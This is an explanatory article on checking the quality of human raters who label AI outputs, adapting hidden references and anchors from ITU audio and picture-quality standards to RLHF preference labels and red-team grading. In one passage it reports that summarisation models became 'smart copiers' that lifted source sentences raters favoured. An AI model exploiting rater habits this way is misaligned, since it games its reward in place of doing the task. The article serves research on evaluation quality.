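# Screening and Weighting Human Raters of AI Outputs with Hidden References and Anchors

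## How human ratings are used in AI training and why raters need checking

Hidden references and anchors are test items that an organiser mixes in with the samples people are judging. A hidden reference is an unlabelled copy of the best sample available, which a competent judge should score at or near the top. An anchor is a sample the organiser has made worse in a known way. Engineers use both in formal listening tests of audio equipment, and discard the scores of listeners who cannot hear the difference between them.

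Developers of AI systems also depend on people's judgments. They pay raters, people who judge AI outputs, mainly for two kinds of label. A preference label records which of two outputs a rater thought better, and developers use it to train models. A safety label records whether a rater thought a prompt or output harmful, or how harmful. Developers use it in training and in grading tests where someone tries to make a model misbehave. An inattentive or biased rater can distort the model or the test result. Developers could borrow control items, which test the rater rather than the system, to address this problem. Whether they help depends on what goes wrong when people rate text.

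### One prompt through the pipeline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was fourteen, and she fears she will burst into tears in front of her future mother-in-law, who might take offence. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. The model writes two summaries of the post. Summary A mentions her doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while Summary B mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. A rater reads the post and both summaries and picks one, and this choice is called a preference label.

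The researchers gathered nearly 65,000 such comparisons and used them to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, higher for summaries that raters would tend to choose. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty for straying from the starting model keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to general requests with labels from about 40 contractors. Their raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was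 more than a hundred times larger.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the picks to the scores. If the reward model gives summary A the score a and summary B the score b, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Over many labels, training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares match the observed ones. Four of the seven raters who compared the two wedding summaries chose A. A reward model fitted only to those seven labels would score A higher by log(4/3),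 or about 0.29, which is close to a tie.

The formula has no term for the rater, so a label from a careful reader counts as much as one from someone clicking at random. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, but the labels still count equally unless someone weights them differently.

Labels are expensive, and companies publish little about how they collect them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. Raters often use a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers usually reduce to a win or loss. By 2026, RLHF had become one of several training stages. The textbook places it alongside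 training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. It is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

### How red-team grading differs

In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into producing something harmful. A human grader then usually judges one output at a time against a policy or a scale. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 raters score 2,904 outputs from 1 (no harm or negative impact) to 5 (severe harm with potentially irreversible consequences), without knowing which model had written them. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader judges successful.

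Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the judgment to the grading software. As a result, whether the model did what the request asked gets confused with whether the output could hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues wrote a guideline that treats requests differently by severity. For weapons or hacking, an output that supplies steps counts as a success even if the steps would fail. For fake news, the output must also be believable enough to do damage, so an absurd story about pirates does not count.

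The cutoff on the scale also affects the result. Using one set of 1-to-5 judgments from an AI judge, Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. Ouyang and colleagues had trouble with the question itself. They first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content.

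Some safety labels can be judged wrong against a written policy, but preference labels seldom can. If the guideline counts hacking steps as a success, a rater who doesn't count them has made a mistake. No comparable rule determines which wedding summary is better. Summary A captures more of the post but gets a detail wrong, while B is accurate but misses the point. This difference affects control items, because whoever writes one must be able to defend its answer.

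### Four reasons for a surprising label

A rater who picks the summary that nearly everyone else rejected, or marks a dangerous output as harmless, may simply be careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as one who considers some share of the items properly and chooses at random on the rest. If careful raters choose summary A over summary B 90% of the time, a rater who is careful on 80% of items chooses A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this shrinks the gap between the two summaries' scores from 2.20 to 1.52. The random choices weaken the preference for A but don't reverse it.

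Lack of skill can do more harm, because the errors it causes may not cancel out. Wan and colleagues noticed during their own labelling that a rater who can program can judge whether code would work. The same rater may not know enough about an unfamiliar country's history to spot a false claim, and may accept an invented one as plausible. Effort does not help much, because a conscientious rater without the knowledge will still lean towards answers that sound right, which language models are good at producing.

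A consistent personal bias is a leaning towards a feature the rater was not supposed to reward. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the common ones. Such biases can be hard to distinguish from legitimate preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which analysed why raters disagree about the same pair of answers, found that individuals differ on how long an answer should be, how it should be laid out, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. A liking for short answers is a bias if the instructions asked for completeness, but a legitimate preference if they asked only which answer the rater would rather receive.

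The remaining cause is honest disagreement about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. They disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention-deficit disorder. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a score of 2 for how well they made clear the limits of an AI.

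The psychiatrist who gave that column of 2s explained in an interview that a high score required the answer to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. A colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but the study does show that ratings that look like a bored rater's can come from a considered standard.

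*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, traces it to ambiguous text and badly framed tasks as well as to the raters themselves. It also separates systematic from random variation.

### What more raters can and cannot fix

The usual response to a doubtful label is to ask more people, which reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. Imagine an output that deserves a 4 on a five-point harm scale. Four raters who make random errors give it 5, 3, 4 and 4, and their average is exactly right. If all four are also one point too lenient, perhaps because none of them recognises a chemical named in the text, they give it 4, 2, 3 and 3, and the average is 3. If a single rater's random error is typically one point, the average of n independent raters has a typical random error of 1/√n points, which is half a point with four raters and a fifth of a point with 25.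 The shared leniency stays at one point however many raters are added, so a larger panel's average looks more reliable but is still too low.

Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and that taking the most common choice among three raters raised this to 77%. Shared bias affected an earlier project by some of the same researchers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how they told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying. Their models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters had used copying as a quick check for accuracy. More raters with the same habit would presumably have approved of the copying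 too. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the raters 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The biases that raters share also depend on how a developer collects the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three preference datasets and finds that raters in two of them often rewarded answers that validate the user, while raters in the third often penalised such answers. One dataset used crowd workers playing the part of a user, and another used votes from real users. A bias found in one pool of raters is therefore not a reliable predictor of bias in another.

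Averaging treats honest disagreement no better. Jafari and colleagues point out that the mean of their psychiatrists' scores matches no psychiatrist's actual standard.

### Reliability, discrimination, validity and agreement

A rater's reliability, discrimination and validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is how closely a rater's judgments repeat when they rate the same item again. Discrimination is the ability to tell samples of different quality apart. Validity is whether the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable and can always tell long answers from short ones, but the labels are valid only if length is what the developer wanted. A rater who gives every output a 2 is also reliable but has no discrimination.

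People who compare AI answers are less consistent than one might expect. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called an answer "much" better and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. Such changes are not always random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that they leaned in a consistent direction in two datasets, and they argue that developers should establish that labels are valid before combining them.

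Most projects do not ask the same person twice. They compare different raters, and the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can flatter them badly when one label is rare. Suppose two raters sort 100 outputs:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 1: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
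| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 outputs. But each of them calls 90% of outputs safe, so even if they had handed out those labels blindly they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the raters had used both labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered scales and missing ratings.

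Raw agreement can mislead on red-team data because most attacks fail. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, a human rater counted 48 of 1,040 outputs as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation software missed 35 of those 48, yet it differed from the rater on only 80 outputs overall, which is 92% raw agreement. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21.

Published figures for agreement among human graders vary widely. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 among four people judging whether attacks had succeeded, while Van Doren and Ford report an alpha of about 0.80. The tasks and statistics differ too much to rank the two groups by these numbers.

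High agreement does not show that raters are judging well, since people who share a bias also agree with one another. Low agreement may come from hard items. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose their main raters, who agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed 77% of the time. The researchers had not set out to test screening, so the comparison is only weak evidence against it, but it does not support the idea that agreement can identify a screened group.

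### What a control item might detect

Agreement statistics compare raters with each other, while a control item compares a rater with an answer fixed beforehand. Control items may therefore reveal problems that agreement statistics cannot. The question is which of the four causes they can detect.

Carelessness should be the easiest problem to catch with planted items, since a rater who chooses at random will get an obvious two-way choice wrong half the time. A planted item can reveal a lack of skill only if it requires that skill. A garbled paragraph, for example, won't show who can spot a false claim in chemistry. A rater biased towards long answers will pass every item in which the better answer is also the longer one, so whoever writes the item has to guess the bias and make the better answer shorter. Planted items may also fail raters who simply disagree with the set score. The psychiatrist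 with the strict standard would have failed a check if one of the mental-health items had been a planted answer that suggested professional help without mentioning that it came from an AI, with 4 as its correct score.

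## What the listening-test standards require

Organisers must be able to defend the correct answer to a control item, which is easier in audio than in text. The hidden reference is the original recording, and an anchor is a copy that the organiser has filtered. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications standards, publishes detailed rules for using both. The main ones are in its *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which engineers cite as BS.1534 or by the name of its test, MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor). ITU lists this edition, the fourth since 2001, as in force.

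### A MUSHRA trial

MUSHRA is for systems that audibly degrade sound, such as internet streaming at low data rates. In each trial the rater hears several versions of one excerpt, about ten seconds long, and can switch between them at will. The original is labelled as the open reference. The unlabelled versions are the outputs of the systems under test, a hidden reference, a low anchor and a mid anchor, so a test of eight systems has 11 unlabelled versions in each trial.

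Both anchors are made with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. The low anchor cuts off at 3.5 kHz, the bandwidth of the circuits broadcasters use to coordinate their work, and the mid anchor cuts off at 7 kHz, the bandwidth of commentary circuits.

The rater gives every unlabelled version a score from 0 to 100. The scale is divided into five equal bands labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. ITU's sample instructions tell raters that at least one version in each trial must get 100, because one of them is the unprocessed original, known as the hidden reference. Raters don't know which version it is. Before the test, they must attend a training session where they hear the full range of flaws.

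### The two exclusion rules

After the test, the organiser excludes any rater who scored the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or the mid anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them. But if more than 25% of the raters scored the mid anchor above 90 on an excerpt, the filter may not have damaged that excerpt much, and nobody should be excluded because of their scores on it.

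Imagine a panel of 20 raters and ten excerpts. One rater's scores look like this:

| Excerpt | Hidden reference | Mid anchor | Share of panel with mid anchor above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male speech | 100 | 64 | 0% |
| Female speech | 97 | 60 | 0% |
| Pop song | 100 | 55 | 0% |
| Orchestra | 86 | 71 | 5% |
| Double bass | 100 | 94 | 35% |
| Castanets | 100 | 40 | 0% |
| Harpsichord | 95 | 52 | 0% |
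| Piano | 100 | 92 | 10% |
| Choir | 98 | 66 | 0% |
| Applause | 100 | 45 | 0% |

The rater scored the hidden reference below 90 on one of the ten excerpts, the orchestra, and that 10% is within the limit. The rater scored the mid anchor above 90 on two excerpts, the double bass and the piano, or 20%, which is enough for exclusion. But 35% of the panel also scored the filtered double bass above 90, presumably because the recording had little sound above 7 kHz for the filter to remove. Without the double bass, the rater scored the mid anchor above 90 on one of nine excerpts, or 11%, and stays on the panel.

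The 15% limit is stricter in short tests. ITU's minimum is five excerpts, and with five or six, one low score for the hidden reference excludes a rater.

The rules are good at catching carelessness. A rater who moves the sliders at random will score the hidden reference below 90 nine times out of ten, and the chance of doing so at most once in ten excerpts is about one in a hundred million. A rater who gives everything 100 fails the mid-anchor rule. But a rater who finds the hidden reference each time and gives every other version a 50 passes both rules, even though the 50s contain no information about the systems.

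That gap matters because the hard part of a MUSHRA test is deciding whether one kind of flaw is more annoying than another, not finding the reference. ITU points out that raters have no trouble hearing medium and large flaws, but neither the hidden reference nor the anchors provide a right answer about which kind is more annoying. A rater choosing between the two wedding summaries, one inaccurate and the other incomplete, faces the same kind of decision.

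### Investigating an odd score

BS.1534 also has a check for individual scores. The organiser takes all the scores that the panel gave one system on one excerpt and finds the quartiles, Q1 and Q3, which enclose the middle half. The distance between them is the interquartile range, or IQR. A score is an outlier if it lies

below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR, or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

Suppose the middle half of the panel scored a streaming system between 55 and 70 on the choir excerpt. The IQR is 15, so the limits are 32.5 and 92.5, and a score of 20 is an outlier.

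ITU asks the organiser to investigate the score of 20 before deleting it, for example by watching a recording of the session for equipment trouble or asking the rater whether the score reflects a real opinion. If the score was a mistake, the organiser may remove it and must say so in the test report. If the rater really found the system that bad, ITU gives no ground for removal. The interview in the mental-health study, in which a psychiatrist explained a long column of 2s, served the same purpose.

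### How screening and anchors change the result

ITU warns that selecting raters before a test makes it more efficient but can limit the relevance of the result too much. In principle, the findings hold only for the experienced listeners who took part, though a larger panel supports a broader claim. ITU also advises caution about excluding listeners after the test, because they differ in which flaws they notice. Limited relevance is a serious problem for developers collecting preference labels, who usually want to learn what a wide range of users would prefer.

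The anchors can also shift the scores of the systems, because raters judge each version partly against the others in the trial. ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, describes an experiment in which laboratories in four countries had viewers rate the same test pictures in two series, one with mostly slightly degraded pictures and the other with mostly badly degraded ones. With two of the three rating methods, the test pictures tended to score lower in the first series and higher in the second. A very poor anchor could presumably also raise the scores of the systems rated alongside it.

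For this reason BS.1534 requires organisers to describe any non-standard anchor in detail, and tells them not to use additional anchors to rescale scores between tests. An attachment lists six properties of a good anchor. They are guidance, and some of them compare a new anchor with those in the original standard:

- The systems under test come out in much the same order as they did with the original anchors.
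- Raters use more of the scale when they score the systems.
- The anchor sounds more like the systems than the original anchors did, even if raters then need longer to judge it.
- Raters can make fine comparisons between systems of middling quality.
- The low and mid anchors score about 20 to 30 points apart.
- The damage depends little on the excerpt.

The filtered double bass fails the last of these requirements, that an anchor resemble the systems being tested. Cutting off the high frequencies is crude damage, and a rater who notices it may still miss the subtler distortions that a streaming system introduces. The requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a more realistic anchor would test the relevant skill better but leave the organiser less sure that every competent rater should mark it down.

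### Measuring raters with repeat items

BS.1534 allows only experienced raters into the final analysis, and it defines experience by performance, which the organiser measures with at least one repeated rating. ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014), or BS.2300, sets out a procedure for this called eGauge. It leaves out the references and anchors and uses only the ordinary test items, so nobody has to know the right scores. It calculates three measures for each rater:

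discrimination = MSS / MSE

reliability = SPAN / MSE

agreement = SPAN / MSD

MSE is the variation between a rater's repeated scores for the same item, and MSS is the variation between that rater's average scores for different items. SPAN is the typical spread of scores across the whole panel, and MSD measures how far the rater departs from the panel.

Suppose a rater hears three items twice and scores them 20 and 24, 50 and 46, and 80 and 84. The scores differ far more between items than between repeats, so discrimination is high, at 1,811 / 8, or about 226. If the same six scores were instead paired as 20 and 80, 50 and 24, and 84 and 46, discrimination would be 393 / 953, or about 0.4.

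A permutation test sets the pass mark. For each rater, the software shuffles which system each score belongs to, separately within each repeat, and recalculates discrimination and reliability. It does this 150 times to find the values that random scoring would produce. A rater below that level adds only noise. For agreement, the software shuffles one rater's scores at a time and compares them with the rest of the panel's scores.

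BS.2300 is inconsistent about whom to exclude. Its introduction excludes only raters who fall short on both discrimination and reliability, while its later table and instructions exclude anyone who falls short on either. Under both rules, agreement is for information only, so raters are not excluded for unusual opinions. This also means that a consistent bias, such as a liking for louder versions, goes undetected.

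### A hidden reference without a regular anchor

MUSHRA is unsuitable for systems whose flaws are barely audible. For those, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015) prescribes a test with three versions of each excerpt. Version A is always the original. B and C are a hidden copy of the original and the output of the system under test, in random order. The rater scores B and C on a scale from 1.0 (very annoying) to 5.0 (imperceptible), and should give exactly one of them a 5.0.

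There is normally no anchor, because here the hidden reference tests the very skill the rater needs. For each trial the organiser subtracts the hidden reference's score from the system's score. A rater who can hear the flaws will mostly produce negative differences, while a rater who is guessing will produce a mix that averages about zero. A one-sided t-test separates the two:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

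Suppose the differences over ten trials are −0.4, −0.6, +0.3, −0.5, −0.2, −0.7, +0.2, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.3. The mean is −0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives t = −2.9. A rater who was guessing would get a t below −1.83 only 5% of the time, so the organiser keeps this rater even though they made two wrong identifications.

The difficulty of the items determines whether the test works. ITU tells organisers to leave easy items out of this calculation, for example those with an average difference between −2.0 and −4.0, because anyone can get them right, which makes weak raters look expert. Items on which nobody can hear a flaw cause the opposite problem, so if the systems seem flawless throughout, the organiser may need to add special trials with low or medium anchors known to be detectable by experts but not by non-experts. If every rater identifies these anchors, the organiser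 has evidence that the systems really are that good, but if some raters miss them, the apparent perfection may be due to poor listeners or an insensitive test.

BS.1116 also says that rejecting raters because their scores depart from the average is "never justifiable", whereas rejecting those who cannot identify the reference is legitimate. It gives the example of a rater who passes the t-test by finding the reference every time, but scores every other system 1.0. Except perhaps in a case this blatant, it says organisers should not discard strange scores from raters who pass, because they would be shaping the results to fit their expectations. If they distrust the data, they should repeat the whole experiment with new raters.

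### Excluding viewers in picture tests

Television engineers use the older screening test in ITU's BT.500, which compares each viewer with the panel average and needs no hidden reference. BS.1116 forbids screening listeners by comparing them with the panel average.

For every picture, the organiser calculates the mean and standard deviation of the panel's scores, and then their kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme scores are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power. If kurtosis is between 2 and 4, the organiser treats the scores as following a normal bell curve and sets limits two standard deviations either side of the mean. Otherwise the limits are √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations away. P is the number of times a viewer's score reaches or passes the upper limit, Q the number of times it reaches or passes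 the lower one, and L the number of scores the viewer gave. The organiser rejects the viewer if

(P + Q) / L > 0.05 and |P − Q| / (P + Q) < 0.3

A viewer with 100 scores, five of them too high and three too low, has 8% outliers and a second ratio of 2/8, or 0.25. The organiser rejects this viewer. With seven too high and one too low, the second ratio is 6/8, or 0.75, and the viewer stays. Under the second condition, the organiser keeps people who are consistently generous or severe and removes those who err in both directions.

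ITU allows the procedure to be applied only once, and only to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people. The wider limits have no effect in panels of that size, because no score in a group of N can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the group's mean, a maximum of 4.1 for 19 people. So when the kurtosis of a picture's scores falls outside the range from 2 to 4, none of those scores can count as an outlier.

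The test can also miss viewers whose data are worthless. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, examined a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores. All four had more than 5% outliers, but the test rejected only three because too many of the fourth viewer's outliers were on the same side. In other datasets, the test removes almost nothing. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that screening based on BT.500 removed 894 ratings, or 0.125% of the total, and no participants. The researchers had already dropped one participant and three sessions for inconsistency, using checks that included repeated images.

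BT.500 also offers a simpler rule based on correlation. The organiser correlates each viewer's scores with the panel means, using both the raw scores (Pearson) and their rank order (Spearman), and keeps the lower result. That result must exceed the average across viewers minus one standard deviation, or a cap of 0.85 or 0.7 (depending on the rating method), whichever is lower. ITU notes that including high and low anchors raises everyone's correlation and narrows the gaps between viewers. Nearly everybody can rank an excellent picture above a terrible one, so obvious items can hide differences in skill.

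### Weighting instead of excluding

The current BT.500 adds a method for difficult conditions, such as crowdsourcing or tests spread over several laboratories. It keeps every viewer but gives inconsistent ones less influence, which ITU calls "soft rejection". The method comes from Li and colleagues, who assume that each score has three parts:

score of rater i on item j = q_j + b_i + random error with standard deviation σ_i

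Here q_j is the item's true quality, b_i is the rater's bias, meaning a general tendency to score high or low, and σ_i is the rater's inconsistency. None of these is known at the start, so the software estimates them in turn:

1. Set each q_j to the plain average of the item's scores.
2. Set each b_i to the average of (score − q_j) over the rater's items.
3. Calculate what remains of each score, e_ij = score − q_j − b_i, and set σ_i to the standard deviation of the rater's remainders.
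4. Recalculate each item's quality as q_j = Σ_i [(score − b_i) / σ_i²] / Σ_i [1 / σ_i²].
5. Update the biases and return to step 3, until the quality estimates stop changing.

These steps follow the program code ITU supplies. The printed formulas use the raw score instead of the remainder in step 3 and omit the stopping threshold, which the code sets at 0.00000001.

Suppose three raters score one item 70, 65 and 20. The software has estimated their biases as 0, +5 and −5, and their inconsistencies as 5, 10 and 20. Removing the biases gives 70, 60 and 25. The weights are 1/25, 1/100 and 1/400, so the most consistent rater gets 76% of the total weight, the next 19% and the last 5%. The weighted average is 66, while the plain average of the raw scores is 52.

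Weighting each rater by the inverse square of their inconsistency, σ_i, gives the smallest expected error. If the raters' errors are independent and the weights w_i add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is Σ w_i²σ_i². This is smallest when w_i σ_i² is equal for all raters, so each weight must be proportional to 1/σ_i². With the three raters above, the typical error is 7.6 points for a plain average, 5.6 if the organiser drops the worst rater and averages the other two, and 4.4 with the weights. Excluding a poor rater discards the little information their scores add. In practice the gain from weighting is smaller, because the software has to estimate the inconsistencies from the same scores.

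Li and colleagues compared the methods on 22 public datasets. Their own method fitted the scores best and gave the narrowest confidence intervals in every dataset. Rejecting viewers with the BT.500 test sometimes widened the intervals, in one dataset from 0.50 to 0.61, because it left fewer scores. However, a good fit and narrow intervals do not prove that the estimates are closer to the true quality, which nobody knows for real pictures.

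Simulation avoids this problem. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, generated 250 datasets with known true scores on a five-point scale, each with 30 ordinary raters and 20 images, and added five raters who answered at random. The typical error was 0.124 with the weighting model, 0.129 with BT.500's correlation rule and 0.143 with its kurtosis test. A stricter correlation rule from another ITU standard, P.910, had an error of 0.287 because it rejected many reliable raters. The weighting model beat the better exclusion rules only slightly, even though it had the advantage that Saupe used the same model to generate the ordinary raters' scores. When an algorithm chose the five added raters' scores to do as much damage as possible, weighting was only a little better than a plain average.

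Researchers now use the method routinely. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) applies it to crowdsourced ratings, and *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025) uses the resulting scores as ground truth for a new dataset. Labels such as "harmful" and "safe" have no numerical scale to average, so researchers usually use Dawid-Skene estimation for them instead, which estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another.

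Like the BT.500 rejection test, the weighting model compares each rater with the rest of the panel. If someone is equally severe on every item, the model subtracts this as bias. If someone is severe only about one kind of flaw, the model counts this as inconsistency and reduces that person's weight, even if the rest of the panel has overlooked the flaw. Li and colleagues set the average bias to zero, because a lenient panel and a set of good items can produce the same scores. Neither weighting nor averaging therefore removes leniency that all the raters share. A planted item could reveal it only if the organiser had an independent reason to expect a particular score.

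## Building control items for text, and what a handful of them can show

An audio engineer makes a mid anchor by filtering the original recording at 7 kHz, and nobody disputes that the copy is worse. Text has no equivalent filter, so someone has to write the damaged answer.

### One prompt and five control items

Suppose a user types: "Write a short message to my dentist. I need to move my appointment from Tuesday at 3 pm to Thursday afternoon because my son is ill." Raters would normally compare two drafts written by models. To build control items, the organiser first needs a hidden reference, and asks two experienced editors to check this one against the request:

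"Hello, I have an appointment on Tuesday at 3 pm. My son is ill, so could I move it to Thursday afternoon? Thank you."

The same prompt then yields five items:

| Control item | What the rater compares | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | The reference with itself | Tie |
| Low anchor | The reference with a message asking what a check-up costs | The reference |
| Mid anchor | The reference with a copy that asks for Friday afternoon | The reference |
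| Padded mid anchor | The reference with a copy that asks for Friday afternoon and adds two sentences of good wishes | The reference |
| Repeat item | Two model drafts from earlier in the session, with the sides swapped | The same draft as before |

Raters who don't read will often fail the low anchor. The mid anchor also catches those who read too quickly to check the day, and the padded copy catches those who reward length. In all three cases the organiser can defend the expected answer by pointing to the user's words.

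A pair of identical answers exposes position bias, a habit of favouring one side of the screen. This bias is hard to isolate in ordinary labels. In the preference dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second answer by a margin of 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Identical answers rule out that explanation. Different answers of equal quality are not a substitute, because raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

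An identical pair works best if raters can choose "tie". If they have to pick a side, a single choice can't show position bias, so the organiser needs several identical pairs. A rater without position bias would pick the same side in all of eight such pairs less than 1% of the time. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) distinguishes raters who always favour one side from those who do so occasionally, when tired or confused, which is a reason to spread the pairs over the whole session.

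Attentive people nearly always pass a check that uses identical answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight raters scored how similar two chatbot answers were, and each saw two pairs in which the answers were identical. Of their 48 scores for these pairs, 46 were the maximum of 5, and the other two were 4s for a single pair. However, anyone who reads both answers will realise the pair is a test.

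The study also included three pairs with matching layouts but very different content, to test whether layout biased raters' judgments. Raters scored these pairs lower than ordinary pairs with dissimilar content on similarity of meaning, but the same or slightly higher on overall similarity. For preference labels, the equivalent would be two answers with the same content, only one of which has headings and bullet points.

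Repeat items need no answer key, but they do need a pass mark, which should depend on how consistent raters normally are on that task. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, showed 10% of the pairs again with the sides swapped, and raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. For the ten people in the chatbot-memory study, the figure was 68% after three days. The raters who scored similarity repeated their exact score in 53 of 72 cases and never changed it by more than one point. An organiser should therefore compare raters with others doing the same task. The second answers are best left out of the results, as in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which showed each rater 40 earlier items again in every batch to measure drift.

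Trap questions are easier to write, but anyone who reads the instruction passes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels for German TikTok comments, used them in a qualifying test. The researchers excluded one candidate who passed the trap questions but agreed too little with the others about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13). *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, instead asks a factual question about the pair, namely which version places the advertisement earlier. For the dentist's message, a correct answer to "Which draft mentions Thursday?" would show that the rater had read both drafts, but not that they would have noticed the wrong day unprompted.

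### Choosing the planted error

A filter's cutoff frequency gives an audio anchor a known severity. The nearest substitute in text is the amount of damage. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) planted seven kinds of error in human-edited translations and, for some kinds, such as scrambled letters, damaged 30%, 60% or 90% of the text. But the amount of damage is a poor guide to how much an error matters. Changing "Thursday" to "Friday" alters one word and spoils the whole message. It is safer to have experts score the damaged versions in a pilot and keep those whose scores fall where the organiser wants them. ITU, for example, suggests a gap of 20 to 30 points between the low and mid anchors.

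Kim and colleagues also checked their answer key. For each of three languages, two native speakers compared the clean and damaged versions of 300 translations without knowing which was which. They preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. This makes the key very reliable, but an item that every native speaker gets right can't separate good raters from mediocre ones.

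Harder errors take more work to create. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first versions were too basic to be useful, and better ones required deleting text, so that a reviewer had to notice that something was missing. The same method works on the dentist's message. If the words "on Tuesday at 3 pm" are deleted, the message still reads well, but the receptionist has to look up the appointment. The item becomes harder partly because it is more debatable, since some raters would call the omission a flaw and others would say that looking up the appointment takes the receptionist five seconds.

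Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors models make on their own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested software that withholds doubtful answers to questions about databases. For each kind of planted error, the relevant check withheld between 70% and 100% of the answers, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. If human raters are similar, their scores on control items will overstate how many real errors they catch.

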